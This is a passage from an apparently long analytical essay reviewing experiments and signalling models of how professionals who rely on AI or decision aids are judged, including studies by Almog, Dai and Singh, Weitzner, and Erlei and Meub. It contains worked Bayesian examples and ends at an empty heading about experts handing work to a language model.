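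The evaluators therefore earned money by picking accurate colleagues, but they still gave lower scores to workers who relied more on the AI. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, and an extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. At that rate, taking the AI's advice three more times lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some workers ranked above colleagues who were ten points more accurate because they had relied less on the AI. Of the 70 evaluators who gave reliance a statistically detectable weight, 69 weighted it negatively. All of them had recently done the same job with the same AI, knowing that someone would judge them for using it.

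In terms of Almog's model, λ is about 0.36. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker who expected such an evaluator would keep her own answer whenever she was more than about 49% sure of it.

Suppose two workers both accept the AI's answer every time it differs from theirs, so both finish with 85% accuracy. Alone, one would be right on 70% of the images and the other on 45%. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the stronger worker will change about 40% of her answers and the weaker one about 61%. Under the evaluators' weights, the weaker worker would score about 7.5 points lower, although both will do equally well in the next session. The lower score is correct as a judgment of personal ability but mistaken as a prediction of aided performance, which is what Almog was paying for.

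Real workers do not all accept every recommendation, so the pair can't settle what the evaluators should have done. That depends on whether, among workers who were equally accurate in the first job, those who relied more on the AI did worse in the second. Almog does not report this comparison in either the 2025 paper or the March 2026 version, so we can't tell whether the penalty cost the evaluators money.

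A score on fifty images is an imperfect measure of a worker's accuracy, since luck alone would typically move it by about six points. A sensible evaluator would therefore look for other evidence, but how often the worker relied on the AI is ambiguous. She may have switched to its answer often because she was weak on her own and kept disagreeing with it, or because she was wise enough to follow a more accurate adviser. Weakness might lead to slightly worse results next time, while the habit of following the AI should lead to better ones.

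The check looks feasible, since Almog has the results of all 135 returning workers in both jobs. Each worker labelled only ten images in the second job, so the scores are noisy. But the penalty was large: evaluators treated 30 extra points of reliance as roughly equivalent to 11 fewer points of accuracy. If a true difference of that size existed, the data would have a reasonable chance of showing it.

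The money at stake was also small. A partner who was ten points more accurate would get one more image right on average, which was worth 25 cents to the evaluator. Some people may have scored the profiles by instinct.

### The penalty at work

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a similar penalty in ordinary office work. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants in total. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to consider them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell anyone they used the tool.

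In the second study, 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, from another person or from no one. They rated the AI user as less competent, less diligent, less independent and lazier than either of the others. The penalty barely changed across 384 descriptions that varied the employee's age, gender and occupation.

In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing their own pay would depend on how well the candidate they chose performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who often used AI were more likely to prefer the daily users.

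Both kinds of manager were hiring for the same task and had the same incentive, so they could not both be right about which candidates would do better on average. At least part of their judgment must have come from their own habits. This supports the view that some of the distrust is a mistake, but it doesn't show which managers were mistaken. The researchers had the data to find out, since they knew how the candidates performed and how often they used AI, but Dolan mentions no comparison between the two kinds of candidate.

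In the last experiment, 1,006 people evaluated applicants for a job that was either manual, such as writing notes by hand, or digital, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital job, the penalty disappeared, and people rated AI users as slightly better suited to it. This looks like a fair judgment of how well people work with AI. For the manual job, evaluators who did not use AI themselves were more likely to see AI users as lazy and therefore a worse fit.

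Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* also reports that the penalty disappears when the evaluators use AI frequently. The distrust may come from unfamiliarity and fade with time, or frequent users may favour people like themselves. The unfamiliarity explanation also fits poorly with an experiment about doctors by Reis, Choi and colleagues, in which the penalty was larger among younger participants, whom one might expect to be more at ease with AI.

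### Whether the raters know something

Defenders of the distrust have a good reply to most of this evidence. People learn from experience that those who need a lot of help are often less capable. If weaker professionals do turn to decision aids more often, marking down doctors who use AI is a sound rule outside experiments, even though it is unfair to a doctor whom a researcher assigned to use AI at random.

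Almog's evaluators had less reason to rely on such a rule, because they were judging real people whose accuracy they had been shown. A general belief about people who need help should add little to a direct measure of how well someone does with it. The rule was probably still true of the workers' unaided skill, because a weaker worker disagrees with the AI more often and so has more chances to switch. The evaluators may have judged how good each person was, when Almog had asked how well the person would do with help. A patient who does the same could turn away the doctor who would have given him the better diagnosis.

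A subtler defence of the distrust does not assume that AI users are less able. If AI makes a task easier, success at it reveals less about the person. The poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), which presents early results from Reif and colleagues, attributes the penalty partly to AI reducing the ability and effort that a good outcome requires.

In at least one setting, generative AI has made people's expertise harder to judge. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without generative AI, and evaluators assessed them. The AI improved the pitches but made them more alike, and the evaluators' errors in judging the writers' expertise grew by an average of 4% to 9%. It is therefore reasonable for an employer to put less weight on a polished pitch written with AI.

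Some penalties that look like prejudice could have a reasonable basis. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Reviewers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. Code is weaker evidence of its author's skill if a machine wrote part of it, so these reviewers had some reason to give the author less credit.

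But giving less credit for good work should lower an estimate no further than the average. It also can't explain why the penalty in that study was larger for women and older workers, unless reviewers already doubted them. (Reif and colleagues found no such differences, so that pattern may depend on the setting.) It doesn't easily explain why Reif and colleagues' participants preferred the employee with human help to the one with AI help, since a colleague can do most of the work too. And it doesn't apply to the advertisements, which described no diagnosis that the doctor could get less credit for.

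Image labellers also differ greatly from experts who face clients. None of Almog's workers was as accurate alone as the AI, so hardly anyone had a good reason to overrule it often. An experienced specialist may have such reasons, and a client might reasonably question the ability of one who never overruled it. The workers were judged by other labellers, who could see everyone's accuracy. Patients usually can't see a doctor's accuracy, so they have more excuse for treating use of the software as a clue to ability.

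Almog argues that his results probably understate the penalty for relying on AI, because real employers use vaguer criteria and real jobs involve more varied tasks. He may be right, but varied tasks also make the penalty easier to defend. If a professional has to do some of the work without the aid, personal ability matters to the employer or client, and someone who marks down heavy reliance is judging something relevant to the job.

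## The view that avoiding the tool signals skill

People who defend the distrust often assume that weaker professionals use decision aids more. Dai and Singh explain why this might be true even if the aid would help every client. They argue that able experts skip a useful test to impress their colleagues, and that less able experts don't copy them because skipping it would harm their clients too much.

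### Why an able expert would skip a useful test

In the model, a client has some condition with probability α, the base rate. The expert is either able or less able, and only she knows which. She examines the client and forms a private hunch, which is right with probability ρ₁ if she is able and ρ₂ if she is less able, where ρ₁ > ρ₂ > 1/2. She can then announce a diagnosis, or order a test that always reveals the truth and costs the client c in money, time or discomfort.

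The client gains B if the expert correctly finds the condition. He loses D if she misses it, and d if she diagnoses a condition he doesn't have. A correct all-clear is worth zero. The expert's own payoff is

u = φU + (1 − φ)rβ

Here U is the client's expected payoff after the cost of any test, and φ is the weight the professional puts on it, between 0 and 1. She also cares about her reputation. She gains r if colleagues are sure she is able, and β is the probability they assign to her being able after seeing whether she tested and what she diagnosed. Dai and Singh mainly have referrals in mind, since general practitioners choose which specialists to send patients to.

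Dai and Singh rule out 17 of the 18 ways the two types could act visibly differently. For example, the able expert can't set herself apart by testing, because a less able expert who copied her would gain both a better reputation and a more accurate diagnosis. In the remaining case, the able expert trusts her hunch and the less able expert tests.

This outcome is stable only if neither type wants to switch. Suppose the hunch is positive, and let q be the probability that it is wrong:

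q = (1 − α)(1 − ρ) / ((1 − α)(1 − ρ) + αρ)

Skipping the test saves the client c but exposes him to an expected loss of q × d. It also earns the expert her reputation, which is worth rω in the same units as the client's payoff, where ω = (1 − φ)/φ. The two conditions are therefore

able expert skips: rω + c ≥ q₁ × d

less able expert tests: rω + c ≤ q₂ × d

After a negative hunch, q is the probability that the hunch is wrong, and B + D, the difference between finding the condition and missing it, replaces d. All four conditions can hold at once because the less able expert's hunches are wrong more often.

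### A worked example

The following example is a simplified special case, and its numbers do not come from the paper. Half of all clients have the condition, and either kind of error costs the client 100. The able expert's hunch is right 90% of the time, and the less able expert's hunch is right 70% of the time. The test costs 8. R stands for rω, the value of a reputation for ability.

Without the test, the able expert's errors reduce her client's welfare by 10 on average, so the test is worth 2 to him. The less able expert's errors reduce her client's welfare by 30, so the test is worth 22. The able expert will skip the test if R is at least 2, and the less able expert will order it if R is at most 22. Between those values the two choose differently, so colleagues correctly infer who is who. If R is 10, the able expert gives up 2 of her client's welfare for a reputation worth 10, while the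 less able expert would have to give up 22 for the same reputation.

The able expert's client should have had the test. Without it, he loses 10 on average, whereas the less able expert's client pays 8 for the test and always gets the right diagnosis. Dai and Singh show that, in general, the able expert's clients do worse whenever the test costs less than the errors it would prevent.

### Reputation, altruism and pay

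Skipping the tool signals ability only when concern for reputation (R) is between 2 and 22. Below 2, the able expert has too little to gain from skipping. Above 22, the less able expert starts to skip as well, so skipping no longer distinguishes the two. In *Top doctors 'undertest' patients to demonstrate diagnostic prowess to peers, study finds*, Ercolano (2020) says the signal fails in specialties that depend heavily on referrals and in those that hardly need them.

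The same rise and fall appears when the base rate varies. With the other numbers unchanged, the types separate at these base rates:

| Value of a reputation for ability (R) | Base rates at which the types separate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% only |
| 5 | 43% to 57% |
| 10 | 34% to 66% |
| 15 | 41% to 59% |
| 22 | 50% only |

Dai and Singh use this range as their measure of undertesting, which means skipping a test that the expert would have ordered if everyone already knew her ability. The measure doesn't count how many clients miss a useful test. At a base rate of 35%, the able expert's negative hunches are reliable enough that her client would gain from the test only after a positive hunch. More importantly, the measure excludes what happens once separation fails. Dai and Singh note that pooling equilibria also exist but set them aside.

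If half of all experts are able, half of clients have the condition and R is 33, there is a stable outcome in which every able expert and half of the less able ones skip the test. Colleagues conclude that someone who skips it has a two-thirds chance of being able. Skipping is therefore worth 22 to a less able expert, which equals the loss to their clients. If R is 44 or more, everyone may skip the test. So as R rises, the range in the table shrinks, but more clients miss a useful test.

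That matters for two of the paper's more surprising conclusions. One is that a more altruistic expert may undertest more. In the example, if r is 30 and experts care equally about reputation and the client, R is 30 and the types can't fully separate. If experts instead put two thirds of the weight on the client, R falls to 15 and the types can fully separate.

The other conclusion is that paying experts to test can backfire. A fee worth 3 to the expert makes skipping less attractive to both types, so the window moves from between 2 and 22 to between 5 and 25. If R is 4, the fee persuades the able expert to test. If R is 24, the fee stops the less able expert from copying her, so skipping signals ability again. Dai and Singh state the result in terms of B. A fee narrows the range of base rates when finding the condition is very valuable to the client and widens the range when finding it is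 less valuable. Insurance coverage for the test and fear of malpractice suits can widen the range in the same way.

These results hold for the range, but in the example both altruism and fees reduce the number of skipped tests. The able expert skips either way, and some of the less able experts who used to copy her go back to testing. Altruism or fees would increase skipping only if everyone tested whenever separation failed. That would require colleagues to be unimpressed by a doctor who unexpectedly skipped the test, but the model starts by assuming they would be impressed.

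### Recording the hunch first

If able experts skip tests only to show their judgment, they might show it another way. Dai and Singh consider a tamper-proof record in which the expert can write down her hunch before ordering the test, so that colleagues can compare the hunch with the result.

This does not produce a separating equilibrium in which only able experts record a hunch before testing. If it did, colleagues would be certain that anyone who recorded a hunch was able, and a wrong hunch would not change their minds. Less able experts could then record hunches too, and get both the reputation and the right diagnosis.

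A pooling equilibrium can arise in which everyone records a hunch and then tests. Colleagues then learn about an expert's ability from whether the test confirms the hunch. If half of the experts are able, a confirmed hunch raises the probability that an expert is able from 50% to 56%, and a refuted one lowers it to 25%. Colleagues learn little from one case, but over many cases a doctor who is right 90% of the time would stand out from one who is right 70% of the time. The disadvantage is that some tests are unnecessary. At a base rate of 35%, the able expert would test even after a negative hunch, although the test costs her client 8 and avoids an expected loss of under 6.

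The pooling equilibrium holds because colleagues assume that anyone who skips the test is less able, while in the separating equilibrium they assume that anyone who skips it is more able. In the example, both equilibria are possible when R is 15 and the odds of the condition are even, so we can't use the model to determine which one a given profession is in. Dai and Singh suggest that a tamper-proof record may be worth having where missed tests do more harm than unnecessary ones.

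### Whether heavy users of tests are less competent

Dai and Singh connect their result to an older belief in medicine, which Schroeder and colleagues expressed in 1974, that doctors who order many tests are making up for weak clinical skills. The best later evidence partly supports this belief. Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010), in *Returns to Physician Human Capital*, studied a US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital that randomly assigned nearly 30,000 patients over 13 years to teams from one of two medical schools. One school was among the best in the country and the other was near the middle. Almost all of the first school's internal medicine trainees passed their board exams at the first attempt, compared with about 85% of the second's. Both schools' teams worked with the same nurses, laboratories and consulting specialists.

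The lower-ranked teams ordered more tests and took longer to order them. Hospital stays under the higher-ranked teams cost 10% less overall and up to 25% less for complicated conditions. Rates of death and readmission were similar for both groups of teams. In a 2008 working paper on the same patients, Doyle and colleagues thought the pattern was consistent with lower-ranked doctors substituting time and tests for the faster judgment of better-trained doctors.

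Doctors with weaker credentials tested more, but their patients fared about as well as those of higher-ranked doctors. This gives no sign that the higher-ranked doctors harmed patients by skipping tests, though deaths and readmissions are coarse measures. The study covers only one hospital and two training programmes, whose habits may differ for reasons other than ability. J-PAL, a research network that summarises randomised trials, leaves open whether other doctors could learn to practise as the higher-ranked ones did.

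The pattern can also arise when experts don't care about their reputations. Suppose both experts care only about the client, and only 30% of clients have the condition, with the example's other numbers unchanged. The less able expert should then test everyone, while the able expert should test only after a positive hunch, which she has with 34% of clients. If half of experts are able, only about a quarter of tested clients have an able expert. Colleagues would be right to suspect that heavy testers are less skilled, even though nobody skipped a test to look skilled.

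Test use also depends on many things besides skill. *Physician Characteristics Associated With Ordering 4 Low-Value Screening Tests in Primary Care* (2018) looked at 2,394 doctors, 18% of whom ordered 39% of all the low-value tests. Doctors on a fee-for-service contract had twice the odds of being in this group as doctors paid a fixed sum per patient. Each extra year since medical school raised the odds by 3%, so they would double after about 24 years. An older review, *Physician characteristics and organizational factors influencing use of ambulatory tests*, found instead that recent graduates tested more, as did doctors with specialty training and those in large group practices. Specialty training does not suggest incompetence, so a colleague who judged doctors by their testing alone would often be wrong.

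There is much less evidence that anyone skips tests to impress colleagues. Dai and Singh interviewed medical professionals, one of whom said that when trainees were watching, some senior doctors skipped tests that protocol required. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013) found that doctors often failed to order useful tests, but that few studies had examined the problem, which leaves open who fails to order them and why.

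Overconfidence would lead doctors to skip tests, as would concern for reputation. Dai and Singh propose using the base rate to tell the two motives apart. Overconfidence should lead to skipped tests when the condition is very likely or very unlikely, and concern for reputation when the odds are closer to even. This works only if the overconfidence is mild. In the worked example, an able expert who thinks she is right 95% of the time expects her errors to cause the client a loss of only 5, so she skips the test at even odds even if she doesn't care about her reputation.

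### A cheap tool that is sometimes wrong

An AI tool is cheaper than most medical tests and makes mistakes. A lower price alone doesn't remove the signal. If the test in the example were free, the range for R would be 10 to 30. The able expert would need a stronger motive to skip the test, but each skipped test would leave her client worse off by 10 instead of 2. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model of decision makers who care about their careers. Some of them deliberately don't consult advisers even when advice is free, and they contradict other people's recommendations too often.

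The tool's accuracy matters more. Dai and Singh write that an imperfect tool gives much the same results if it is more accurate than the expert's own judgment. In the example, a free tool that is right 95% of the time gives advice worth 5 to the able expert's client and 25 to the less able expert's client, so the two types still separate when R is between 5 and 25.

Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time, making it more accurate than the less able expert but less accurate than the able one. If its errors are unrelated to the expert's, each expert does best to follow the more accurate of the tool and her own hunch. The less able expert's client gains 15 from the tool, while the able expert's client gains nothing. Able experts can therefore ignore it without making anyone worse off, and people who infer that its users are less able are right. This is the most favourable case for the distrust,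 but it requires able experts to be more accurate than the tool, and almost nobody outperformed the tool in Almog's image-labelling experiment.

When a tool is free to consult, everyone may look at its recommendation, and the choice colleagues can observe is whether to follow it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models this choice. A worker sees an algorithm's forecast and then predicts one of two outcomes. The algorithm is more accurate than a low-skill worker and less accurate than a high-skill one. The manager sees both forecasts and then the outcome, and the worker wants only to seem skilled.

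Weitzner proves that workers can't sustain the best arrangement, in which low-skill workers follow the algorithm and high-skill workers follow their own judgment. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove high skill, so every worker would override it. In the equilibrium he finds, high-skill workers always report their own view, and low-skill workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it. In his numerical illustration, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers then almost never defer to the algorithm, and average accuracy is 58.5%, below the 60% the algorithm would achieve alone.

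When Weitzner's formulas are applied to the 70% and 90% experts with an 85% tool, the less able expert overrides the tool in about two thirds of disagreements. She is right about 75% of the time, when she could have been right 85% of the time by always following it. Because she disagrees with the tool more often than the able expert does, she still overrides it in about 25% of all cases, compared with 22% for the able expert. Colleagues therefore learn almost nothing from an override until they know the outcome. The probability that the expert is able is then 65% if the override was right and 33% if it was wrong.

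The workers in Weitzner's model care only about their reputation, and a doctor who also cared about her patients would override good advice less often. But Almog's workers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see whether they did, which is closer to how Weitzner's low-skill workers behave than to how the less able experts behave in Dai and Singh's separating equilibrium.

### Who is watching, and who sets the price

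In Dai and Singh's account, doctors signal their skill to colleagues, who can read the patient's record and know the base rate. Colleagues can therefore recognise when a doctor did without a test that a weaker doctor would have needed. A patient who reads an advertisement has none of this information, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether patients give doctors any credit for avoiding software. A blood test also leaves a record, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot in private. If less able doctors can secretly use one, they can imitate able doctors without harming their patients, and appearing to work alone no longer signals skill.

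The motive seems to extend beyond referrals. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) ran an online experiment in which other people's opinions had no effect on participants' pay. Participants still disregarded AI advice out of concern for how they would look, and did worse as a result. Dai and Singh allow for this, since their r can include respect and job satisfaction. R may therefore be well above zero even for professionals who never depend on a colleague's recommendation.

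The model also assumes that experts can't set their own prices, which is often true of American doctors because insurers and Medicare largely determine their fees. Many lawyers and financial advisers do set theirs, so a skilled one might signal her ability by charging more or offering a refund if she is wrong, while still using the software. This may not work for long if weaker experts copy stronger ones' prices, as they do in Liu and colleagues' theory.

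## The laboratory test of the signalling view

Dai and Singh predict that able experts will sometimes turn down a useful tool. This is hard to check in a real profession, where nobody has a reliable measure of each expert's ability. Erlei and Meub therefore built a small online market in which they assigned the abilities themselves and paid participants according to the coins they earned. Experts in this market set their own prices, and clients see whether they use the tool, whereas Dai and Singh had colleagues in mind as the observers. In two experiments, able experts rented a decision aid less often than less able ones. But most clients did not infer that experts who refused the aid were more able, which is the inference that would make refusing worthwhile.

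### The market

Each group had three experts and three clients, who usually dealt with one another for 25 rounds. In every round each client had a problem, which had a 40% chance of being big and was otherwise small. Solving it was worth 150 coins to him. He could choose an expert, or stay out of the market and collect 15 coins. Experts had a cheap treatment that solved only small problems and an expensive one that solved both kinds. A client could see which treatment he got and whether it worked, but if he got the expensive one he never learned whether the cheap one would have been enough.

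Each group had one able expert, who was accurate 75% of the time, and two less able experts, who were accurate 50% of the time. Everyone knew about this mix, but clients did not know which expert was which. Clients could recognise an expert from one round to the next, so experts could build a reputation. Diagnosing took no skill. The expert pressed a button, and the program returned an answer with the accuracy assigned to her type.

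The expensive treatment always cost the client 100 coins, of which the expert kept 40. The expert chose a price of 40, 60 or 80 coins for the cheap treatment, of which she kept 20, 40 or 60. At 60 coins she earns the same from either treatment, so she has no reason to give the wrong one. At 80 coins she earns more by giving everyone the cheap treatment, and at 40 coins she earns more by giving everyone the expensive one.

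The table shows what a client can expect from an expert who charges the honest price and follows her diagnosis.

| Expert's accuracy | Problem left unsolved (client loses 60) | Cheap treatment works (client gains 90) | Expensive treatment (client gains 50) | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (less able) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| 75% (able) | 10% | 45% | 45% | 57 |
| 90% | 4% | 54% | 42% | 67 |

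An expert who sells everyone the expensive treatment gives the client 50 coins every time. A client who knows only that one expert in three is able expects about 46 coins from an honest one, so he is better off with the expert who overtreats everyone. He would prefer an honest expert only if he were at least 59% sure that she was able. An able expert could offer him 57 coins, but she cannot prove that she is able.

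After ten rounds, every expert could raise her accuracy to 90% for a fee of 10 coins a round, which her clients paid. In half of the groups in the first experiment, she could buy a skill that made her diagnoses more accurate. In the other half, she could rent a decision aid, which she could still ignore with one click. Clients saw which experts had bought the skill or rented the aid.

### Why only the aid lets able experts stand out

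An expert who buys the skill is right 90% of the time, whatever her ability was before, and her client can expect about 57 coins after the fee. A client can expect the same from an able expert who doesn't buy it, but only if the client is certain she is able. An able expert therefore gains nothing by refusing the skill.

The aid is different because a client can't be sure that the expert will use it. Let w be the probability that a renter ignores the aid or uses it wrongly, and g the probability that a renter is able. The client's expected income from a renter is then

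(1 − w) × 57 + w × (30 + 17g)

The last bracket is what an unaided expert offers, 40 + 17g, minus the 10 coins that the client has paid for nothing. An expert who doesn't rent offers 40 + 17n, where n is the probability that a non-renter is able. If clients believe that only able experts don't rent, n is 1 and the non-renter offers 57. The renter offers less than that whenever w is above zero. So the able expert gains by not renting, provided that clients take this as a sign of ability and less able experts don't do the same.

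Less able experts can refuse too, but to compete they also have to charge the honest price, and their mistakes then start to show. They leave 20% of problems unsolved, twice the able expert's rate, so a client who keeps count will become suspicious. Erlei and Meub rely on this to limit copying, but the limit is fairly weak. By Bayes' rule, a client who starts out 80% sure that a copying expert is able would typically need about 15 visits before his confidence fell below 59%, and only 15 rounds were left when the aid appeared. A client who starts at 60% would fall below that level after one unsolved problem.

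The researchers' prediction also depends on an assumption about how experts reason. If all experts reason perfectly about one another, no stable outcome has the able expert alone refusing unless she already has every client, in which case the less able experts are indifferent between renting and refusing. In other stable outcomes, one less able expert rents and serves clients who want a safe choice, while the other copies the able expert. When clients learn slowly and the able expert has few of them, it can even be stable for her to be the only one who rents. To get their prediction, the researchers assume that each expert expects the others to choose at random, which has described people's first moves well in other strategic experiments.

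### The first experiment

The first experiment had 300 American participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the ten rounds before the skill or the aid became available, able and less able experts charged the same prices and attracted similar numbers of clients. As predicted, the able ones could not profit from their advantage. But the theory also predicted that all experts would sell only the expensive treatment. Instead, the most common choice was the highest price for the cheap treatment, and 29% of big problems got the cheap treatment, which could not solve them.

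Experts bought the skill 64% of the time, and able experts did so about as often as less able ones. Experts also rented the aid 64% of the time, but less able experts rented it more often. In the first round it was available, 84% of less able experts and 56% of able ones rented it. Over all 15 rounds, less able experts rented it 73% of the time and able ones 45%.

The purchase raises able experts' accuracy by 15 points and that of the less able by 40. This smaller gain doesn't explain why able experts bought the aid less often, because the skill offered the same gains and they still bought it. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because each group had only 25 able experts. In the skill groups the estimated gap between the types was 2 points, with a standard error of 8, which is roughly how far chance alone would move such an estimate. In the aid groups it was 26 points, with a standard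 error of 7. The difference between the two gaps is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than estimated.

The two halves of the experiment also differ in more than one way. The aid could be ignored, and the instructions called it an algorithm. Some able participants may have trusted their own diagnosis and disliked paying for a machine's. Experts overall rented the aid as often as they bought the skill, so there was no general dislike of algorithms, but the able ones could still have disliked them.

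Prices fit the signalling view better. Able experts who rented the aid charged the highest price 61% of the time and the honest price 20% of the time, while able experts who did not rent it charged the honest price 49% of the time. We would expect this difference if some able experts wanted to be recognised as able, because good diagnosis benefits clients only under honest pricing. The less able experts showed no such difference.

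### Repeated visits and single visits

In the second experiment, 312 people from another recruitment platform played a version with the aid only, and the fee rose to 12 coins. About half again played all 25 rounds. The others played only one round after the aid appeared, with their earnings from that round multiplied by four.

In a single round, clients have no time to find out who is copying the able experts, so less able experts can refuse the aid without risk. Each expert then wants to do the opposite of the other two. If both others rent, she should refuse, since clients will take her for the able one and come to her. If neither rents, she should rent to attract clients who don't want to gamble on the other two. The only equilibrium is for each expert to rent half the time, whatever her ability.

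With repeated visits, 90% of less able experts and 52% of able ones rented the aid in the first round. The gap averaged about 18 percentage points, shrinking over time because less able experts rented the aid less. With a single visit, 79% of less able experts and 67% of able ones rented it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Erlei and Meub conclude that able experts hold back when they have a reputation to build, and their results point in that direction. But a significant gap in one condition and an insignificant gap in the other do not show that the two gaps differ. The gap was about 25 points larger with repeated visits, with a standard error of about 15 points, so a difference this large would occur roughly one time in ten even if repeated visits had no effect. The effect is plausible but needs to be tested in a larger sample.

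### What clients could have inferred

These rates are the a and b of Bayes' rule, and the researchers fixed s at one third, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much a client should have learned from seeing an expert rent the aid. Over all 15 rounds of the first experiment, the probability that a renter was able is

(1/3 × 0.45) / (1/3 × 0.45 + 2/3 × 0.73) = 0.24

For an expert who did not rent, the same rule gives a 0.50 probability of being able. A client who thought less of a renter's personal ability was therefore right. Without the aid, renters would diagnose correctly 56% of the time on average and non-renters 63%. This 7-point gap is much smaller than the 25-point gap between able and less able experts, because able experts rented the aid nearly half the time and less able experts declined it about a quarter of the time.

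A renter who follows the aid, however, is right 90% of the time, so her expected accuracy depends on how likely she is to follow it. Clients in the second experiment thought on average that about 30% of renters would not use the aid. If that is right, renters as a group would be correct about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for non-renters. But the client also pays the fee. By the formulas above, he would expect 50.1 coins from a renter and 48.6 from a non-renter if both charge the honest price. If the aid were free, the renter's advantage would be more than 11 coins.

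The table repeats the calculation for the other conditions. The income columns use the 30% figure except in the last row, where clients' average estimate was 22%.

| Condition | Able experts who rent | Less able experts who rent | Renter is able | Non-renter is able | Income from renter | Income from non-renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first round | 56% | 84% | 25% | 58% | 50 | 50 |
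| Experiment 1, all 15 rounds | 45% | 73% | 24% | 50% | 50 | 49 |
| Experiment 2, repeated visits, first round | 52% | 90% | 22% | 71% | 48 | 52 |
| Experiment 2, single visit | 67% | 79% | 30% | 45% | 50 | 48 |

In every row, a renter is less likely to be able than a non-renter, but whether the client should avoid her varies. In the first round of the second experiment, the types' renting decisions differed so much that a non-renter was the better choice. In the other rows, the renter was slightly better or the two were equally good.

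The incomes are also sensitive to the guess about how many renters ignore the aid. With the rates from all rounds of the first experiment, the non-renter becomes the better choice once w passes about 37%. The true figure could be above or below that, since Erlei and Meub do not report how often renters ignored the aid, and the 30% leaves out experts who use it badly.

Not everyone charged the honest price. In the first experiment, renters charged the highest price about 45% of the time and non-renters about 30%. A client might therefore have had a good reason, unrelated to ability, to avoid renters.

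### What clients and experts thought renting meant

After the last round of the second experiment, the researchers asked clients how likely it was that an expert who rented the aid was able. Among those who had played with repeated visits, 51% gave a figure above one third, which meant they thought renting made an expert more likely to be able. Another 17% thought it made no difference. Only 32% correctly gave a figure below one third (the true probability in the first round was 22%), although clients had the instructions, knew the mix of abilities and had watched the market for 15 rounds.

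Some of the 51% may not have viewed renters favourably. A client who had no idea and answered 50% would count as thinking better of renters, because the starting point was one third. But even if many clients were guessing, they did not show a competence penalty. In the vignette experiments, by contrast, people who knew almost nothing about a doctor rated her lower for using AI.

The experts' answers fit the theory just as poorly. Most experts (59%) understood that less able experts were more likely to rent the aid, and only 6% said that able experts were. Yet 80% expected clients to think that a renter was more likely to be able. If they believed this, refusing the aid would have been a poor way to look skilled. The question may have confused them, though, because experts who expected an unfavourable reaction had to enter a negative number.

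Erlei and Meub reply that the minority accounts for the result. With repeated visits, none of the able experts who expected clients to think less of renters rented the aid in the first round. The other able experts rented it almost as often as the less able did. With a single visit, able experts who expected clients to think less of renters rented it half the time, exactly as the theory predicts.

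This is the best evidence in the paper that signalling was the motive, but it comes from very few people. Of the 25 able experts in the condition with repeated visits, 13 rented the aid in the first round. None of those 13 can have belonged to the group that expected the unfavourable reading, so that group had at most 12 members. The researchers advise caution about results from such small subgroups. They also asked about beliefs at the end, so as not to influence the game, and an able expert who had refused the aid for 15 rounds might well have told herself afterwards that clients respected her for it.

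### What clients did

Beliefs matter here only if they change whom clients choose. In the first experiment, clients in the aid groups were no more or less likely to leave an expert because she rented the aid, and renting had no significant effect on how many clients she attracted. But clients were about 21 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere in the next round if an expert had left their problem unsolved by giving them the cheap treatment, and they avoided experts who charged the highest price.

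The researchers count one exception as support for their theory. Able experts who refused the aid and also charged the honest price attracted more clients, while less able experts who did the same did not. But clients could not see who was able, and the visible choices of the two types were identical, so the refusal alone can't explain why the able experts attracted more clients. The most likely explanation is that these experts solved more problems and clients came back. Refusing the aid may still have persuaded some clients to try an expert, but good results seem to have kept them.

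This also helps explain why the aid did clients so little good. With the aid, experts got both the diagnosis and the treatment right in 53% of cases, up from 40%. But efficiency, which Erlei and Meub measure as the share of the market's possible gain that participants achieved, rose only from 61% to 63%. The fees used up much of the improvement, many experts did not rent the aid, and clients gave them little reason to because they neither rewarded nor punished renting.

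### Whether the distrust rests on real differences in ability

In their conclusion, Erlei and Meub suggest that negative attitudes to professionals with decision aids "may be rooted in actual ability differences". This combines the claim that users are less able than non-users with the claim that clients distrust users for that reason.

The experiments give the first claim some support. When abilities differ and the aid helps weaker experts most, weaker experts use it more. This selection pattern appeared on two platforms and at two prices.

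How far the laboratory result carries over to a profession depends on the experiment's design. Two thirds of the experts were less able, and the aid brought everyone to the same level. The experts knew for certain how good they were, and an expert who pressed the button could not take pride in her diagnosis or worry about losing her skill. A real lawyer or doctor has to judge her own ability, and a weak one who overrates herself may see no need for help. Real professionals may also use an aid because their employer bought it, or because the client pays nothing extra. Any of these would weaken the link between use and ability, and in some professions the more able might even adopt aids first. Only tests of working professionals can show how use and ability are related in practice.

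The experiments give little support to the second claim. Renters in this market really were less able, and clients had enough information to work that out. Most did not, and the minority who did had no clear effect on whom clients chose. If people distrust doctors who use AI because they have reasoned correctly about who uses it, it is odd that clients with much better information reasoned so badly. Real patients could have learned the connection through longer experience than 15 rounds can provide. They could also have a general dislike of software, in which case their distrust would match real differences in ability only by coincidence.

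### Experts who hand the work to a language model

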